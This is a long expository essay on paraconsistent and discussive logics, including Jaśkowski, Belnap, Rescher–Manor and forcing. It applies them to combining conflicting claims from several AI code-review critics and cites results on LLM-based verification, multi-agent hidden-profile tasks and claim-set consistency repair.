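*Adaptive logics*, which Diderik Batens pioneered in Belgium, treat every claim as consistent until a contradiction turns up. They have a fixed core of rules that always apply, and further classical rules that apply only on the assumption that certain contradictions do not occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with five premises, here relettered: a; "not-a or b"; "not-b or c"; not-c; and "c or d". The reasoning runs as follows:

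1. From "c or d" and not-c, infer d, assuming that c is not contradictory.
2. From a and "not-a or b", infer b, assuming that a is not contradictory.
3. From b and "not-b or c", infer c, assuming that b is not contradictory.
4. Both c and not-c are now on record, so the assumption in step 1 was wrong. Withdraw d.

The premises never changed. The reasoner withdrew d because it discovered a conflict that had been there all along.

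*Logics of formal inconsistency*, which began with Newton da Costa's work in Brazil, include a way to state the assumption that a claim X is consistent, written ∘X. X and not-X together do not imply everything, but they do once ∘X is added. A system can therefore reason classically about the claims it has marked as consistent and more cautiously about the rest.

Both approaches limit the damage from contradictions that the system has noticed. But either would still derive "p and q" from B and C, because the adaptive example joins c and not-c by adjunction and da Costa's system C₁ keeps the classical rules for "and". They help even less if the system has dropped the denials. An adaptive reasoner would then find no conflict, apply all of classical logic and conclude that the patch is exploitable. C₁ has an axiom that if X and Y are each consistent, "X and Y" is too. A system that marked p and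 q as consistent because it had lost the evidence to the contrary would therefore have to mark "p and q" as consistent as well.

### A language model as the source of the values

Belnap's computer needs somebody to tell it which simple claims are true. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this. The model supplies the *interpretation function*, the part of a logic's semantics that assigns values to simple claims. Systems that combine language models with logic usually have the model translate a problem into logic and pass it to a separate reasoner.

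For each simple claim, the program uses two separate prompts to check whether the model can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. The program repeats each prompt several times and stores the pair of majority answers. "Verified, not refuted" corresponds to true, and "refuted, not verified" to false. The other two combinations correspond to Belnap's "both" and "neither". For instance, a model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because people already lived there but the date is right from a European point of view.

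As long as the stored answers stay fixed, the reasoner provably remains sound and complete, meaning that it derives all the conclusions that follow in its logic and no others. The proof holds even if the answers are wrong, so it doesn't show that the model is accurate.

An extended journal version, which Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) published under the same title, tests that accuracy. The researchers took 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Three large models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones judged them, all now well behind the best. In the baseline, the model simply said whether each answer was true or false. The scores are macro-F1:

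| Test and models | One prompt, true or false | Two prompts | Share given a definite verdict with two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, large models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA, large models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

The two-prompt method scored higher than the baseline, but it was scored only on the pairs for which it gave a definite verdict, while the baseline had to answer every question. Some of the gain presumably comes from skipping hard questions, and a fairer comparison would let the baseline skip its least confident answers too. The method also used roughly twice as many tokens.

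About 30% of the pairs were "both" for large and smaller models alike. It is unclear how much this reflects the claims themselves. In a breakdown of SimpleQA by topic, the GPT models both verified and refuted 59.0% of the claims on average, and almost never answered "neither". The Claude models answered "both" for 19.6% and "neither" for 30.4%. The conflicts recorded for a panel would therefore depend a good deal on which company's models were on it.

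The reasoner contains contradictions as intended, keeping them separate from the other statements. Allen and colleagues built a set of 228 statements about medicines, including some deliberately false rules, such as that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The reasoner derived 712 more statements. GPT-4o checked them, which revealed 92 conflicts, 25 of them over derived claims that particular opioids are not addictive.

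But the program asks the model only about simple claims. It calculates the value of "p and q" with a clause like Belnap's, which makes the conjunction verified if p and q are both verified, and refuted if either is refuted. If p and q each have the value "both" (verified and refuted), so does "p and q", even though nobody has asked the model whether it can verify the two together. One could ask the model about the conjunction directly, but the logic could not use the answer, because the values of p and q already determine the result.

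### When evidence against a claim is just the remainder

The two prompts do avoid a mistake that is common in *annotated logic*, which replaces Belnap's marks with numbers. Each claim gets a degree of evidence for it and a degree of evidence against it, both between 0 and 1. One can plot the pair as a point in a square whose corners are Belnap's four values. The point (1, 1) is "both" and (0, 0) is "neither". The degree of contradiction is

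evidence for + evidence against − 1,

which is positive if the evidence conflicts and negative if there is too little of it.

In practice, most applications measure only the evidence for a claim and take the evidence against it to be whatever is left over from 1. They then combine the pairs from several sources, usually by taking the lowest figure for each kind of evidence. In September 2026, Nakamura, Drummond and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Evidence Sources in Paraconsistent Logic*, proved that this procedure can never report a conflict. If m is the lowest degree of evidence for the claim from any source, and M is the highest, the lowest degree of evidence against it is 1 − M. The degree of contradiction is then

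m + (1 − M) − 1 = m − M,

which cannot be above zero. Half of the square is out of reach. The version of the logic in common use divides the square into twelve states, and three of them, including outright contradiction, can never occur. Two more can occur only if all the sources give exactly the same figure.

Other ways of combining the figures go wrong differently. Suppose B puts the evidence for p at 0.9 and C puts it at 0.1, so that the evidence against p is 0.1 and 0.9:

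| How the system combines the figures | Evidence for p | Evidence against p | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of each | 0.1 | 0.1 | too little evidence |
| Highest of each | 0.9 | 0.9 | conflict |
| Lowest for, highest against | 0.1 | 0.9 | p is false |

Taking the highest of each looks right here, but it can never show a shortage of evidence. It would treat two critics who are guessing, at 0.4 and 0.6, as being in mild conflict. The third method always gives a degree of contradiction of zero. In each case, the choice of method determines whether the system can report a conflict, whatever the critics say.

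Nakamura and colleagues recommend measuring the evidence for and against a claim separately. Their example is a student with exam marks between 8.0 and 9.0 out of 10 and engagement marks between 2.4 and 3.6. For the claim that the student has met the course's aims, the usual procedure gives 0.24 for and 0.10 against, which suggests a lack of evidence even though there were seven assessments. Treating the exams as evidence for the claim and poor engagement as evidence against it gives 0.845 and 0.70, which shows a clear conflict. This is a reason to ask AI critics for the case for and the case against each claim, as Allen and colleagues do, and to be wary of tools that give each reported fault a single score.

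Better figures for p and q still do not give a correct figure for "p and q". Annotated logic assigns a conjunction the lower of the two claims' degrees of supporting evidence and the higher of their degrees of opposing evidence. If p and q each have 0.9 for and 0.9 against, so does "p and q", and the system records strong evidence for a joint claim that both critics reject. To lower that figure, the system would need a record that the evidence for p came from B and the evidence for q came from C.

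## What may be inferred if every claim stays with its speaker?

The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski was the first to deliberately build a logic that tolerates contradictions. He designed it for discussions in which each participant is consistent but the participants contradict one another. It does not join different speakers' claims as Belnap's computer and annotated logic do.

### Jaśkowski's problem

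Jaśkowski presented the logic to the scientific society of Toruń in March 1948, in *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems*. One of his examples, quoted in De Martin Polo's *Discussive Logic*, is the physics of his day. Physicists explained different groups of results with different hypotheses, some of which contradicted each other. Explosion would let a physicist prove anything from these hypotheses taken together, but no physicist reasons that way.

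He set three requirements for a solution. A contradiction should not always make every statement derivable, the logic should be rich enough for practical inference, and it should have an intuitive justification. He based the justification on discussion between people.

The idea may be older than the paper. Urchs (2025), in *The Beginnings of Toruń Logic*, argues that Jaśkowski had probably worked it out by the end of the war and reconstructed it after losing nearly all his manuscripts in Warsaw, though the evidence is circumstantial. The paper appeared in Polish, and logicians abroad largely overlooked it until it was translated into English in 1969. Urchs also defends the odd English name *discussive logic*, because the Polish name means a logic of discussion and the usual alternative, "discursive", suggests rambling.

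### Reading an assertion as "possibly"

Listing a statement X among established results normally means that X is true. Jaśkowski attached a reservation to each entry, so that X holds only "in accordance with the opinion of one of the participants in the discussion". He also allowed a second reading, on which X is true for some admissible meaning of its terms. For instance, if B counted a partner company with a login as an attacker and C did not, each would be right in their own sense of "attacker".

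He wrote the reservation as ◊X, "possibly X". An impartial arbiter could record everybody's assertions in this form without endorsing any of them.

The symbol ◊ comes from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. A model in this logic contains several *worlds*, and each world makes every simple claim either true or false. Within one world, "not", "and" and "or" behave classically. Jaśkowski chose the modal system S5, in which ◊X is true if X is true in at least one world, and □X ("necessarily X") is true if X is true in all of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each participant gets one world, in which everything that participant believes is true.

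The definition of consequence is then:

Y follows from X₁, …, Xₙ in the discussion if and only if ◊Y follows from ◊X₁, …, ◊Xₙ in S5.

Whenever each premise is somebody's opinion, the conclusion must be somebody's opinion too. Explosion, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, fails this test because B can hold p and C can hold not-p without either of them holding an unrelated claim q.

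### The critics as worlds

The three critics of the patch give three worlds. As before, p is the claim that an attacker can control the input, q that the length check can be bypassed, and r that the patch is exploitable.

| Claim | B's world | C's world | Holds with B and C? | A's world | Holds once A joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | yes | true | yes |
| not-p | false | true | yes | false | yes |
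| q | false | true | yes | true | yes |
| not-q | true | false | yes | false | yes |
| p and q | false | false | no | true | yes |
| p or q | true | true | yes | true | yes |
| neither p nor q | false | false | no | false | no |
| r | false | false | no | true | yes |
| not-r | true | true | yes | false | yes |

With only B and C in the discussion, p, not-p, q and not-q all hold, but "p and q" does not, because it is false in both worlds. Belnap's clauses marked "p and q" as told true and "p or q" as told false. This model avoids both mistakes because a compound claim holds only if it is true within at least one critic's position. Jaśkowski rejected adjunction for the same reason, pointing out that "it may happen that P and Q have been advanced by different persons" (quoted in Ciuciura 2013, *Non-Adjunctive Discursive Logic*).

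This protection does not depend on the denials. If the system loses B's not-q and C's not-p, as in the phantom exploit, only ◊p and ◊q remain. "p and q" still doesn't follow, because those two entries are compatible with a discussion in which nobody holds both p and q. The strict policy of acting only on claims that nobody disputes failed in this case.

When A joins, "p and q" and r both hold because A asserts them. The conjunction still does not follow from p and q as separate entries, so a tool that split A's report into two findings, p and q, would lose A's joint claim.

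A larger finite table of truth values could not do the same job for discussions of every size. Nicolás-Francisco (2022), in *On the Polish “Via Modalization” Approach to Paraconsistency*, reports that Jerzy Kotas, one of Jaśkowski's students, showed in 1974 that the logic needs infinitely many values. In the model, the value of a claim is in effect the set of participants who hold it, and a discussion can have any number of participants, so the number of possible values has no limit. For a fixed panel of three, eight values would be enough, one for each possible set of supporters.

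### What two premises can do together

Keeping claims apart has a high price. Suppose the premises and the conclusion Y contain only the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "if". Then Y follows from several premises only if one of them implies it alone. The proof is short:

1. Suppose no premise implies Y alone.
2. For each premise Xᵢ, there is then a possible world wᵢ in which Xᵢ is true and Y is false.
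3. Put all these worlds into one model. Every premise is true in at least one of them, so ◊X₁, …, ◊Xₙ are all true.
4. Y is false in every world of the model, so ◊Y is false, and Y does not follow.

Tautologies such as "p or not-p" still follow, but they follow from any premise. Graham Priest and Richard Routley used this argument against discussive logic. According to Urchs's *Powerful Paraconsistent Logic* (1993), they concluded that combining what several participants know can yield nothing new, and called the logic "useless" for real-life inference.

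The limit affects even a single critic, because it applies to entries on the list. Suppose the system enters A's statements "p and q" and "if p and q, then r" separately. Then r does not follow from the two entries. The ordinary "if X then Y" is true in the world of anyone who denies X, so the entries are compatible with a discussion in which one person holds "p and q" but denies r, and another accepts the conditional only because they deny "p and q".

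The remedy is to conjoin everything a speaker asserts into one position before reasoning begins. A's position is then a single premise that implies r by classical logic. A rule that all the critics accept belongs in every position. To do this, a review tool would have to store each critic's whole report, since a merged list of faults does not record which statements came from the same critic.

If every claim stays with its speaker, nothing can be inferred by combining claims from different speakers. Suppose one critic reports that the program uses version 2 of a library, and another reports that version 2 has a known flaw. The critics don't disagree, and an engineer would conclude that the program contains the flaw. But neither report implies this alone, so it can't be inferred from the discussion. It is clearly desirable to combine some claims across speakers, but it is difficult to decide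 how much combining is safe.

### An "if" that refers to the whole discussion

Jaśkowski knew that the ordinary "if" was too weak here, so in the 1948 paper he replaced it with *discussive implication*. It is written X →d Y and defined as ◊X → Y, where → is the ordinary "if". Nasieniewski and Nicolás-Francisco (2025), in *On some concepts constituting discussive logic*, read it as "if someone stated X in the discussion, then Y".

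Modus ponens works again with this connective. Suppose one participant asserts X and another asserts X →d Y ("if someone asserts X, then Y"). "Someone asserts X" is a fact about the whole discussion, so it is true in every world, including the second participant's. So Y is true in that world too, which means somebody holds Y. Explosion does not return, because "if someone asserts X, then if someone asserts not-X, then Y" is not a law of the logic.

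Urchs used the new connective to answer Priest and Routley. X and Y together imply the negation of "X →d not-Y", although neither premise implies it alone. Translated, this conclusion means "Y, and someone asserts X". The proof of the limit fails for such statements because their truth depends on other worlds, so combining worlds from different models can turn them from false to true. Urchs is right that two premises can yield something new, but the new conclusion here is only about who asserts what. The limit still holds for ordinary claims about the patch.

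The connective can also bring back the phantom exploit. C thinks the length check is broken, so C would accept that if an attacker can control the input (p), the patch is exploitable (r). C also thinks that no attacker can control the input, and therefore that the patch is safe. If the system translates C's conditional as p →d r, B's assertion of p is enough to trigger it. The system then derives r and attributes it to C, who denies it.

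Even the rule on which all three critics agree can go wrong in translation. Classical logic treats these two versions as equivalent:

- (p and q) →d r
- p →d (q →d r)

The first version requires somebody to hold "p and q", so nothing follows from B asserting p and C asserting q. The second requires only that somebody asserts p and somebody asserts q, so B and C together give r. A language model that converts reviews into formulas would have to choose the right version every time, but the English sentence "if an attacker controls the input and the check can be bypassed, the patch is exploitable" doesn't specify who has to assert what.

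### An "and" that keeps two claims apart

A year later, Jaśkowski added a *discussive conjunction* in a short note, *On the discussive conjunction in the propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems*. He defined X ∧d Y as "X and ◊Y", which can be read as "X, and someone asserts Y". Nasieniewski and Nicolás-Francisco point out that Jaśkowski gave no intuitive reading of the connective, and that Urchs was apparently the first to give one.

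The formula p ∧d q is true for B and C because B holds p and C asserts q. It follows from p and q entered separately, so a form of adjunction is valid for this connective. The plain "p and q" does not follow from p ∧d q, and neither does r under the first version of the rule. Recording p ∧d not-p does not cause explosion, since it only means that speakers disagree.

The definition marks only the second claim as reported. In 1977 Newton da Costa and Lech Dubikajtis marked only the first instead. For a simple list of entries the choice makes no difference, because in S5 both versions hold whenever somebody asserts X and somebody asserts Y. But De Martin Polo warns that different definitions produce different logics once negation is involved. For example, "not (X ∧d not-X)" is a law under Jaśkowski's definition. If both parts carried ◊, the same formula would mean that the participants do not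 disagree about X, which is often false.

A system that uses the connective ∧d has to keep "one critic says" in front of each claim in the final report, or readers will mistake p ∧d q for an ordinary conjunction.

### Minutes of a discussion

Urchs tells a story about friends on a train to Łódź who argue over whether it will pass through Kunowice. A little green logician writes down everything they say, but gives up after finding both a sentence and its negation on the sheet, because anything now follows. Urchs thinks this is a mistake, since the friends are arguing sensibly and none of them would claim that Kunowice and Łódź are the same town. Discussive logic would let the logician keep recording the argument without concluding that anything follows from it.

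But a claim holds in the discussion only in the sense that at least one critic holds it. With all three critics present, both r and not-r hold, so an engineer deciding whether to merge the patch learns only that the question is open. A guess by one critic also counts as much as a claim that twenty critics have tested.

Ciuciura uses the logic's special "if" to define a stronger negation that amounts to "nobody holds X". Applied to not-X, it means nobody rejects X, so the minutes can list "p or q" as unanimous. The minutes still omit the speakers' names, because ◊ means only "someone".

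### A critic who contradicts themselves

The claims p and not-p cannot both be true in any one world, so if "p and not-p" appears as a single entry, every statement follows from it, even if all the other speakers are consistent. Urchs quotes Priest's complaint that a logic with this feature is only "half-heartedly" paraconsistent. Urchs replies that opposing claims from different people are a normal part of discussion, but a person who asserts both at once should perhaps be excluded from it.

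This policy is reasonable for a meeting but harder to apply to long written reviews, where a critic may assert p on the first page and not-p on the ninth without ever joining them. The two claims are harmless as separate entries. But ordinary reasoning within a report requires conjoining each critic's statements into one position, which produces "p and not-p" and causes explosion. A system would therefore have to test each position for consistency first, and rerun or set aside any critic that fails. A program can test a handful of simple claims by trying every combination of truth values, but it may miss a contradiction in free text.

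### How ordinary logic can return

Formalising Jaśkowski's idea by putting "someone says" in front of each simple claim gives exactly classical logic, with both explosion and adjunction. *A note on formalizing discussive logic* (Omori and Sedlár, 2025) proves this for a translation that Priest and Koji Tanaka used in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's article. They translated p as ◊p, left "not", "and", "or" and "if" unchanged, and applied Jaśkowski's definition of consequence. The encyclopedia has since removed the translation.

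This translation fails for B and C. "p and q" becomes "someone says p, and someone says q", which is true, but the system now treats it as the translation of the joint claim. C's denial of p becomes "nobody says p", which contradicts B's entry, so the two entries together imply everything. The extra ◊ in the definition of consequence doesn't fix either problem, because every statement is now about the whole discussion and has the same truth value in every world, so adding "possibly" changes nothing.

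Software could easily repeat this mistake by labelling each simple claim "a critic says" and passing the labelled claims to an ordinary reasoner. Adding the critics' names to the labels does not prevent it. Omori and Sedlár note that replacing ◊p with "critic 1 possibly says p, or critic 2 possibly says p" leads to the same collapse.

One repair is to use a modal system weaker than S5. In S4, for example, the Priest and Tanaka translation no longer gives explosion. The choice of system matters much less for Jaśkowski's own translation, since Tomasz Furmanowski proved in 1975 that every system between S4 and S5 produces the same discussive logic. The translations differ because Jaśkowski left simple claims as they were and put ◊ in front of the finished statement. This placement matters because "someone holds (p and q)" is a different claim from "someone holds p, and someone holds q".

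Omori and Sedlár have two further objections to the model with one world per participant. Each world makes every claim either true or false, so the model implies that if anybody holds an opinion on anything, somebody holds an opinion on everything. A critic who has studied only the input path would still need a view on the length check. Jaśkowski's definition of consequence does not require choosing that view, because it covers every model in which the entries hold. But a program that stores one world for each critic would have to supply one.

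The other objection concerns reports of what others say. In S5, if a participant holds that somebody holds p, then somebody does hold p. So if B wrongly reports that another critic called the input path unsafe, the report still counts as correct in S5.

Omori and Sedlár's preferred repair gives each critic the set of all worlds compatible with what that critic believes. A critic holds X only if X is true in every world in the set. For a critic who never looked at the length check, q is true in some of these worlds and false in others, so the critic holds neither q nor not-q. Each participant also has a separate operator, so with two participants, "someone holds X" becomes "□₁X or □₂X", where □₁ refers to the first participant's set and □₂ to the second's. Omori and Sedlár show that adjunction fails under this translation. Explosion also fails if they replace S5 with a standard logic of belief,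 in which a participant can be wrong. They worked out the case of two participants and left larger discussions for later work.

### When joining is safe

Ciuciura found that discussive logic allows some joining of claims, which he calls a weak adjunctive property. One may infer "X and not-Y" from X together with "nobody holds Y". If nobody holds Y, then Y is false in every world, including the world of whoever holds X, so that person already holds the joint claim. With only B and C present, nobody holds r, so one may join p to not-r and infer "An attacker can control the input, but the patch is not exploitable", which is B's view.

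This rule relies on every critic having a view on Y. Suppose three critics report on the input path and none mentions memory leaks. Their silence does not mean that they all think there is no leak. A system that treated it that way could conclude "an attacker can control the input, and there is no memory leak", which is unsupported if no critic checked for leaks. When reports are incomplete, the system should add a claim to a critic's position only if the critic has asserted it or it follows from what the critic has asserted.

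### What the logic assumes about speakers

The intended reading treats the speakers as separate, self-consistent and sincere.

Keeping claims separate means that each world represents a different party to the discussion. Repetition is harmless because ◊ does not count supporters, so ten copies of B's world have the same consequences as one. But if B and C are two runs of the same model, the minutes would present one model's inconsistent output as a dispute between two reviewers. Treating the two runs as a single speaker would be worse, because their conjoined position contains both p and not-p, which causes explosion.

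Self-consistency is necessary because a contradictory position has no world to represent it.

Sincerity matters because Jaśkowski's reading treats an assertion as an opinion. If "asserts" means only that a claim appears in a model's output, the minutes can be accurate even when a debater is arguing for an assigned side. But they then don't establish whether what the debater wrote expresses a position at all.

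## How many claims from different speakers can safely be joined?

The two library reports are that the program uses version 2 and that version 2 has a known flaw. Discussive logic cannot combine them to conclude that the program contains the flaw. Other methods can, because they allow joining claims that do not conflict.

AI panels often fail to combine information held by different members. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) uses a test from social psychology called the *hidden profile*, in which each member of a group has only part of the information needed to find the best option. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, 15 models attempted 65 such tasks. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the information did so 80.7% of the time. The groups failed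 largely because agents did not recognise that others might know things they did not. A better rule for joining claims would therefore help only if the agents first stated what they know.

### Maximal consistent subsets

Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, proposed reasoning from the consistent parts of an inconsistent collection. A subset of the claims is a *maximal consistent subset* if all its claims can be true together and adding any other claim from the collection would produce a contradiction. Within such a subset, all of classical logic applies, including adjunction. There are then two kinds of consequence:

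- A *weak consequence* follows from at least one maximal consistent subset.
- An *inevitable consequence* follows from every maximal consistent subset.

The two library reports are compatible, so the only maximal consistent subset contains both, and "the program contains the flaw" is an inevitable consequence. If a third critic says that the program uses version 3 instead of version 2, there are two maximal consistent subsets, one for each version. That conclusion is then only a weak consequence, but "version 2 has a known flaw" is still an inevitable one.

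Rescher and Manor found weak consequence too broad, because it can include claims that contradict each other, and inevitable consequence too narrow. They suggested using a preference criterion to select some of the subsets and accepting whatever follows from every selected subset.

Weak consequence also produces false conjunctions if the system enters each speaker's claims separately. Critic B asserts p (an attacker can control the input) and not-q (the length check cannot be bypassed), while critic C asserts not-p and q. These four claims have four maximal consistent subsets:

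| Subset | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| p, not-q | B |
| not-p, q | C |
| p, q | nobody |
| not-p, not-q | nobody |

"p and q" is a weak consequence because the third subset entails it. Inevitable consequence avoids this error, but it also loses "p or q", on which B and C agree, because the fourth subset does not entail it.

As with discussive logic, the solution is to enter each speaker's whole position as a single premise. B's premise is then "p and not-q" and C's is "not-p and q". They contradict each other, so each forms a subset on its own. Neither subset implies "p and q", but both imply "p or q" and the denial of "p and q", so the two points of agreement survive.

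Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, recommends this for discussions because the results depend heavily on how the premises are divided. Each maximal consistent subset then represents a group of participants who do not contradict one another. Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2024), in *Variations on distributed belief*, use the same groups to define what several agents believe collectively. A group *cautiously* believes what follows in all of its maximal consistent subgroups, and *boldly* believes what follows in at least one. A speaker who contradicts themselves belongs to no consistent subgroup, so their position is left out, whereas in discussive logic the same speaker would cause explosion.

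### When nobody objects

These methods join any claims that don't conflict. Suppose B never examined the length check and C never examined the input path, so B's position is just p and C's is just q. Because p and q are compatible, "p and q" is an inevitable consequence, even though no speaker's position supports it.

Batens goes further and looks for *implicit agreement*. If one participant states "p and q", another denies p, and nobody disputes q, Batens concludes that everybody implicitly agrees on q, because people in a discussion should contradict statements they disagree with. Claims agreed on in this way can then be joined. In one example, the first participant states "p and q", and the second states not-p and "not-q or r". Only p is in dispute, so q and "not-q or r" both count as agreed. Together they imply r, although neither participant stated it.

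This may be reasonable for a faculty meeting, which is one of Batens's examples. It is much less reasonable for AI critics that each look for one class of bug, because their silence on other matters means little. The second participant may also have accepted "not-q or r" only because they thought q was false.

### Levels and forcing

*Inference and Necessity* (Schotch and Jennings, 1980) measures how badly a collection of premises conflicts by its *level*, the smallest number of consistent groups the collection can be divided into. A consistent collection has level 1, and p together with not-p has level 2. A premise that contradicts itself fits into no consistent group, so a collection containing one has no finite level.

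They then say that premises of level n *force* a conclusion if, however you divide them into n consistent groups, at least one group implies it. At level 1, forcing is the same as classical implication.

The four separate claims of B and C have level 2. There are two ways to divide them:

1. {p, q} and {not-p, not-q}
2. {p, not-q} and {not-p, q}

Neither group in the second division implies "p and q", so "p and q" is not forced. Forcing therefore avoids the false conjunction even though the system has split up the positions. However, neither group in the first division implies "p and not-q", so B's actual position is not forced either. To preserve it, the system would again have to enter it as a single claim.

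Forcing still allows some joining. Weber, in a review of *On Preserving*, a collection of essays on this approach, explains it with the pigeonhole principle. If three premises have to fit into two groups, at least two of them must share a group. From any three premises X, Y and Z in a collection of level 2, one may therefore infer

(X and Y) or (X and Z) or (Y and Z).

The rule asserts that at least two of the three claims are true together. Suppose one critic says that a bug was introduced in March, another says April, and a third says that it affects only Windows users. The two dates cannot both be right, so the rule gives "The bug affects only Windows users, and it was introduced in March or April." This combines information from all three critics without choosing between the dates. It is still wrong if the bug was introduced in February, because two conflicting answers can both be wrong.

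Makaś (2016), in *A Certain Version of Preservationism*, objects that forcing can reach one conclusion from contradictory premises. In one example, two speakers agree on p but disagree on r, and a third says that p implies q. Each division groups the third speaker's premise with that of one of the other two, so q is forced, but the premises that support it change from one division to the next. Makaś proposes a stricter rule that rejects q, because it requires the same premises to stay together in every division and imply the conclusion. That seems too strict for a panel, since the first two critics agree on p, the only part of their positions needed to derive q.

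A more serious weakness of forcing is that an irrelevant disagreement can block a useful inference. Suppose the two library reports are on record, and two other critics disagree about whether a variable name is confusing. The collection now has level 2, and one can divide it into two groups, each containing one library report and one side of the naming dispute. The diagnosis needs both reports, so it is no longer forced. Inevitable consequence does not have this problem, because both library reports belong to every maximal consistent subset.

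The following table compares the methods on the joint claims discussed so far:

| Premises | Joint claim | Weak | Inevitable | Forced | Discussive logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two library reports | program contains the flaw | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The same reports and a naming dispute | program contains the flaw | yes | yes | no | no |
| B's and C's claims, entered separately | p and q | yes | no | no | no |
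| B's and C's whole positions | p and q | no | no | no | no |
| Only the warnings p and q, without the denials | p and q | yes | yes | yes | no |

The last row is the phantom exploit. It has the same logical form as the first row, two compatible claims from two speakers, so a rule that checks only compatibility can't accept one and reject the other. A system that joins claims therefore has to keep denials and record what each speaker examined.

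### Letting selected claims through

*Chunk and permeate* is a method for using such additional information. Brown and Priest introduced it in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004), and applied it to the early calculus, which treated an infinitely small quantity as both zero and non-zero. To find the slope of x², for instance, one takes a small quantity d and calculates

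((x + d)² − x²) / d = 2x + d.

Dividing by d requires that d is not zero, but the next step sets d to zero to get 2x. The method puts these two assumptions in separate *chunks*, each of which is consistent, and lets only the result of the division pass from the first to the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one specifies which statements may pass between each pair of chunks, then repeatedly draws classical conclusions within each chunk and passes on the permitted statements. The method's conclusions are the statements that one can eventually derive in a designated chunk.

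In the patch example, B and C would each have a chunk, and a third chunk would hold the verdict. If B had traced the input path carefully and C had tested the length check, the system could pass only B's claims about the input and C's claims about the check into the verdict chunk. That chunk would then contain p and q, and therefore r, that the patch is exploitable. If C had traced the input path and B had tested the check, it would contain not-p and not-q, and the verdict would be that the patch is safe.

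The logic does not determine which claims to let through, so the conclusion is only as good as that choice. *Chunk and permeate III* (Mortensen, Priest and Benham, 2014) uses the method to reconstruct the physicist Paul Dirac's apparently inconsistent reasoning about the delta function. In a note to the paper, Mortensen disagrees with Brown and Priest about what such a derivation achieves. Because someone who blocks some of the premises' consequences does not fully accept the premises, Mortensen regards the method as a way to discover results that still need a proper justification. On that view, "p and q" would be a reason to test the patch.

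### Why probable claims can have an improbable conjunction

Even if claims are compatible and each is probably true, their conjunction may be improbable. In the *lottery paradox*, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, but they cannot all lose. Littlejohn (2024) makes the general point that beliefs can each be probable even if they are inconsistent together.

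Suppose three claims are each 80% likely to be true. The probability that all three are true depends on how their errors overlap. It is 40% if no two claims are ever false together, because the three 20% chances of error then add up to 60%. It is 80% if the claims are always false together, and about 51% (0.8³) if the errors are independent. The individual probabilities do not determine which case applies, and assuming independence is particularly unsafe when the speakers share a model.

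The same calculation gives a limit on how many claims a system can join. If each claim has a probability of error e, and the conjunction must have a probability of at least t, one can always join up to

(1 − t) / e

claims, however their errors are related. For claims that are 95% likely and a verdict that must be at least 80% likely, the limit is 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. Independence would not raise it, because 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. In practice, the difficulty is to obtain a trustworthy value for e.

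In the *preface paradox*, an author believes every claim in their book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true. A code reviewer who lists 40 faults and adds that at least one is probably a false alarm is in a similar position. If we drop "probably" from the warning, it contradicts the list.

The methods give different results if the system enters the 40 faults and the warning separately. Forcing keeps each fault but not the conjunction of all 40, as a sensible reader would. Inevitable consequence keeps none of the faults, because each is missing from some maximal consistent subset. But it does yield "at least 39 of the 40 faults are real", because every such subset contains at least 39 of them. The reviewer never claimed this, and a dozen of the faults might be false alarms. The method reaches this conclusion because its subsets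 drop no more claims than needed to remove the contradiction, whether or not the remaining claims are true.

### Repairing a set of claims in ordinary language

The logical methods need claims in a formal language, but language models can work with ordinary sentences. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use one to make a set of claims consistent while removing as few as possible. Their program, QXR, works as follows:

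1. Give a model the whole set and ask whether it is consistent. If the answer is yes, stop.
2. If the answer is no, search for a minimal conflict, a group of claims that cannot all be true but would be consistent without any one of them.
3. Remove a claim from that conflict and return to step 1.

The search in step 2 repeatedly divides the claims in half and asks the model whether each half is consistent on its own. If both are, the conflict must involve claims from each, so the program keeps one half in every check while it narrows down the other.

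Comparing claims in pairs would miss some conflicts. If the patch is exploitable exactly when p and q are both true, then any two of the claims p, q and "the patch is not exploitable" can be true together, but all three cannot. Pairwise comparison also takes 435 checks for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100, whereas the number of checks needed to find a small conflict by repeatedly splitting the claims in half grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims.

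He and colleagues compared QXR with a single prompt that asks the model for the largest consistent subset. They built sets of about 30 claims from two fact-checking collections, VitaminC and FEVER, and used RAMDocs, a collection of conflicting search results. In the table, precision is the share of retained claims that belong in a correct repair, and recall is the share of claims in the correct repair that the method retained.

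| Test and model | Single prompt: precision | Single prompt: recall | QXR: precision | QXR: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.997 | 0.617 | 0.975 | 0.957 |
| VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.654 | 0.574 | 0.985 | 0.968 |
| FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| RAMDocs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.962 | 0.814 | 0.887 | 0.854 |
| RAMDocs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.905 | 0.822 | 0.860 | 0.952 |

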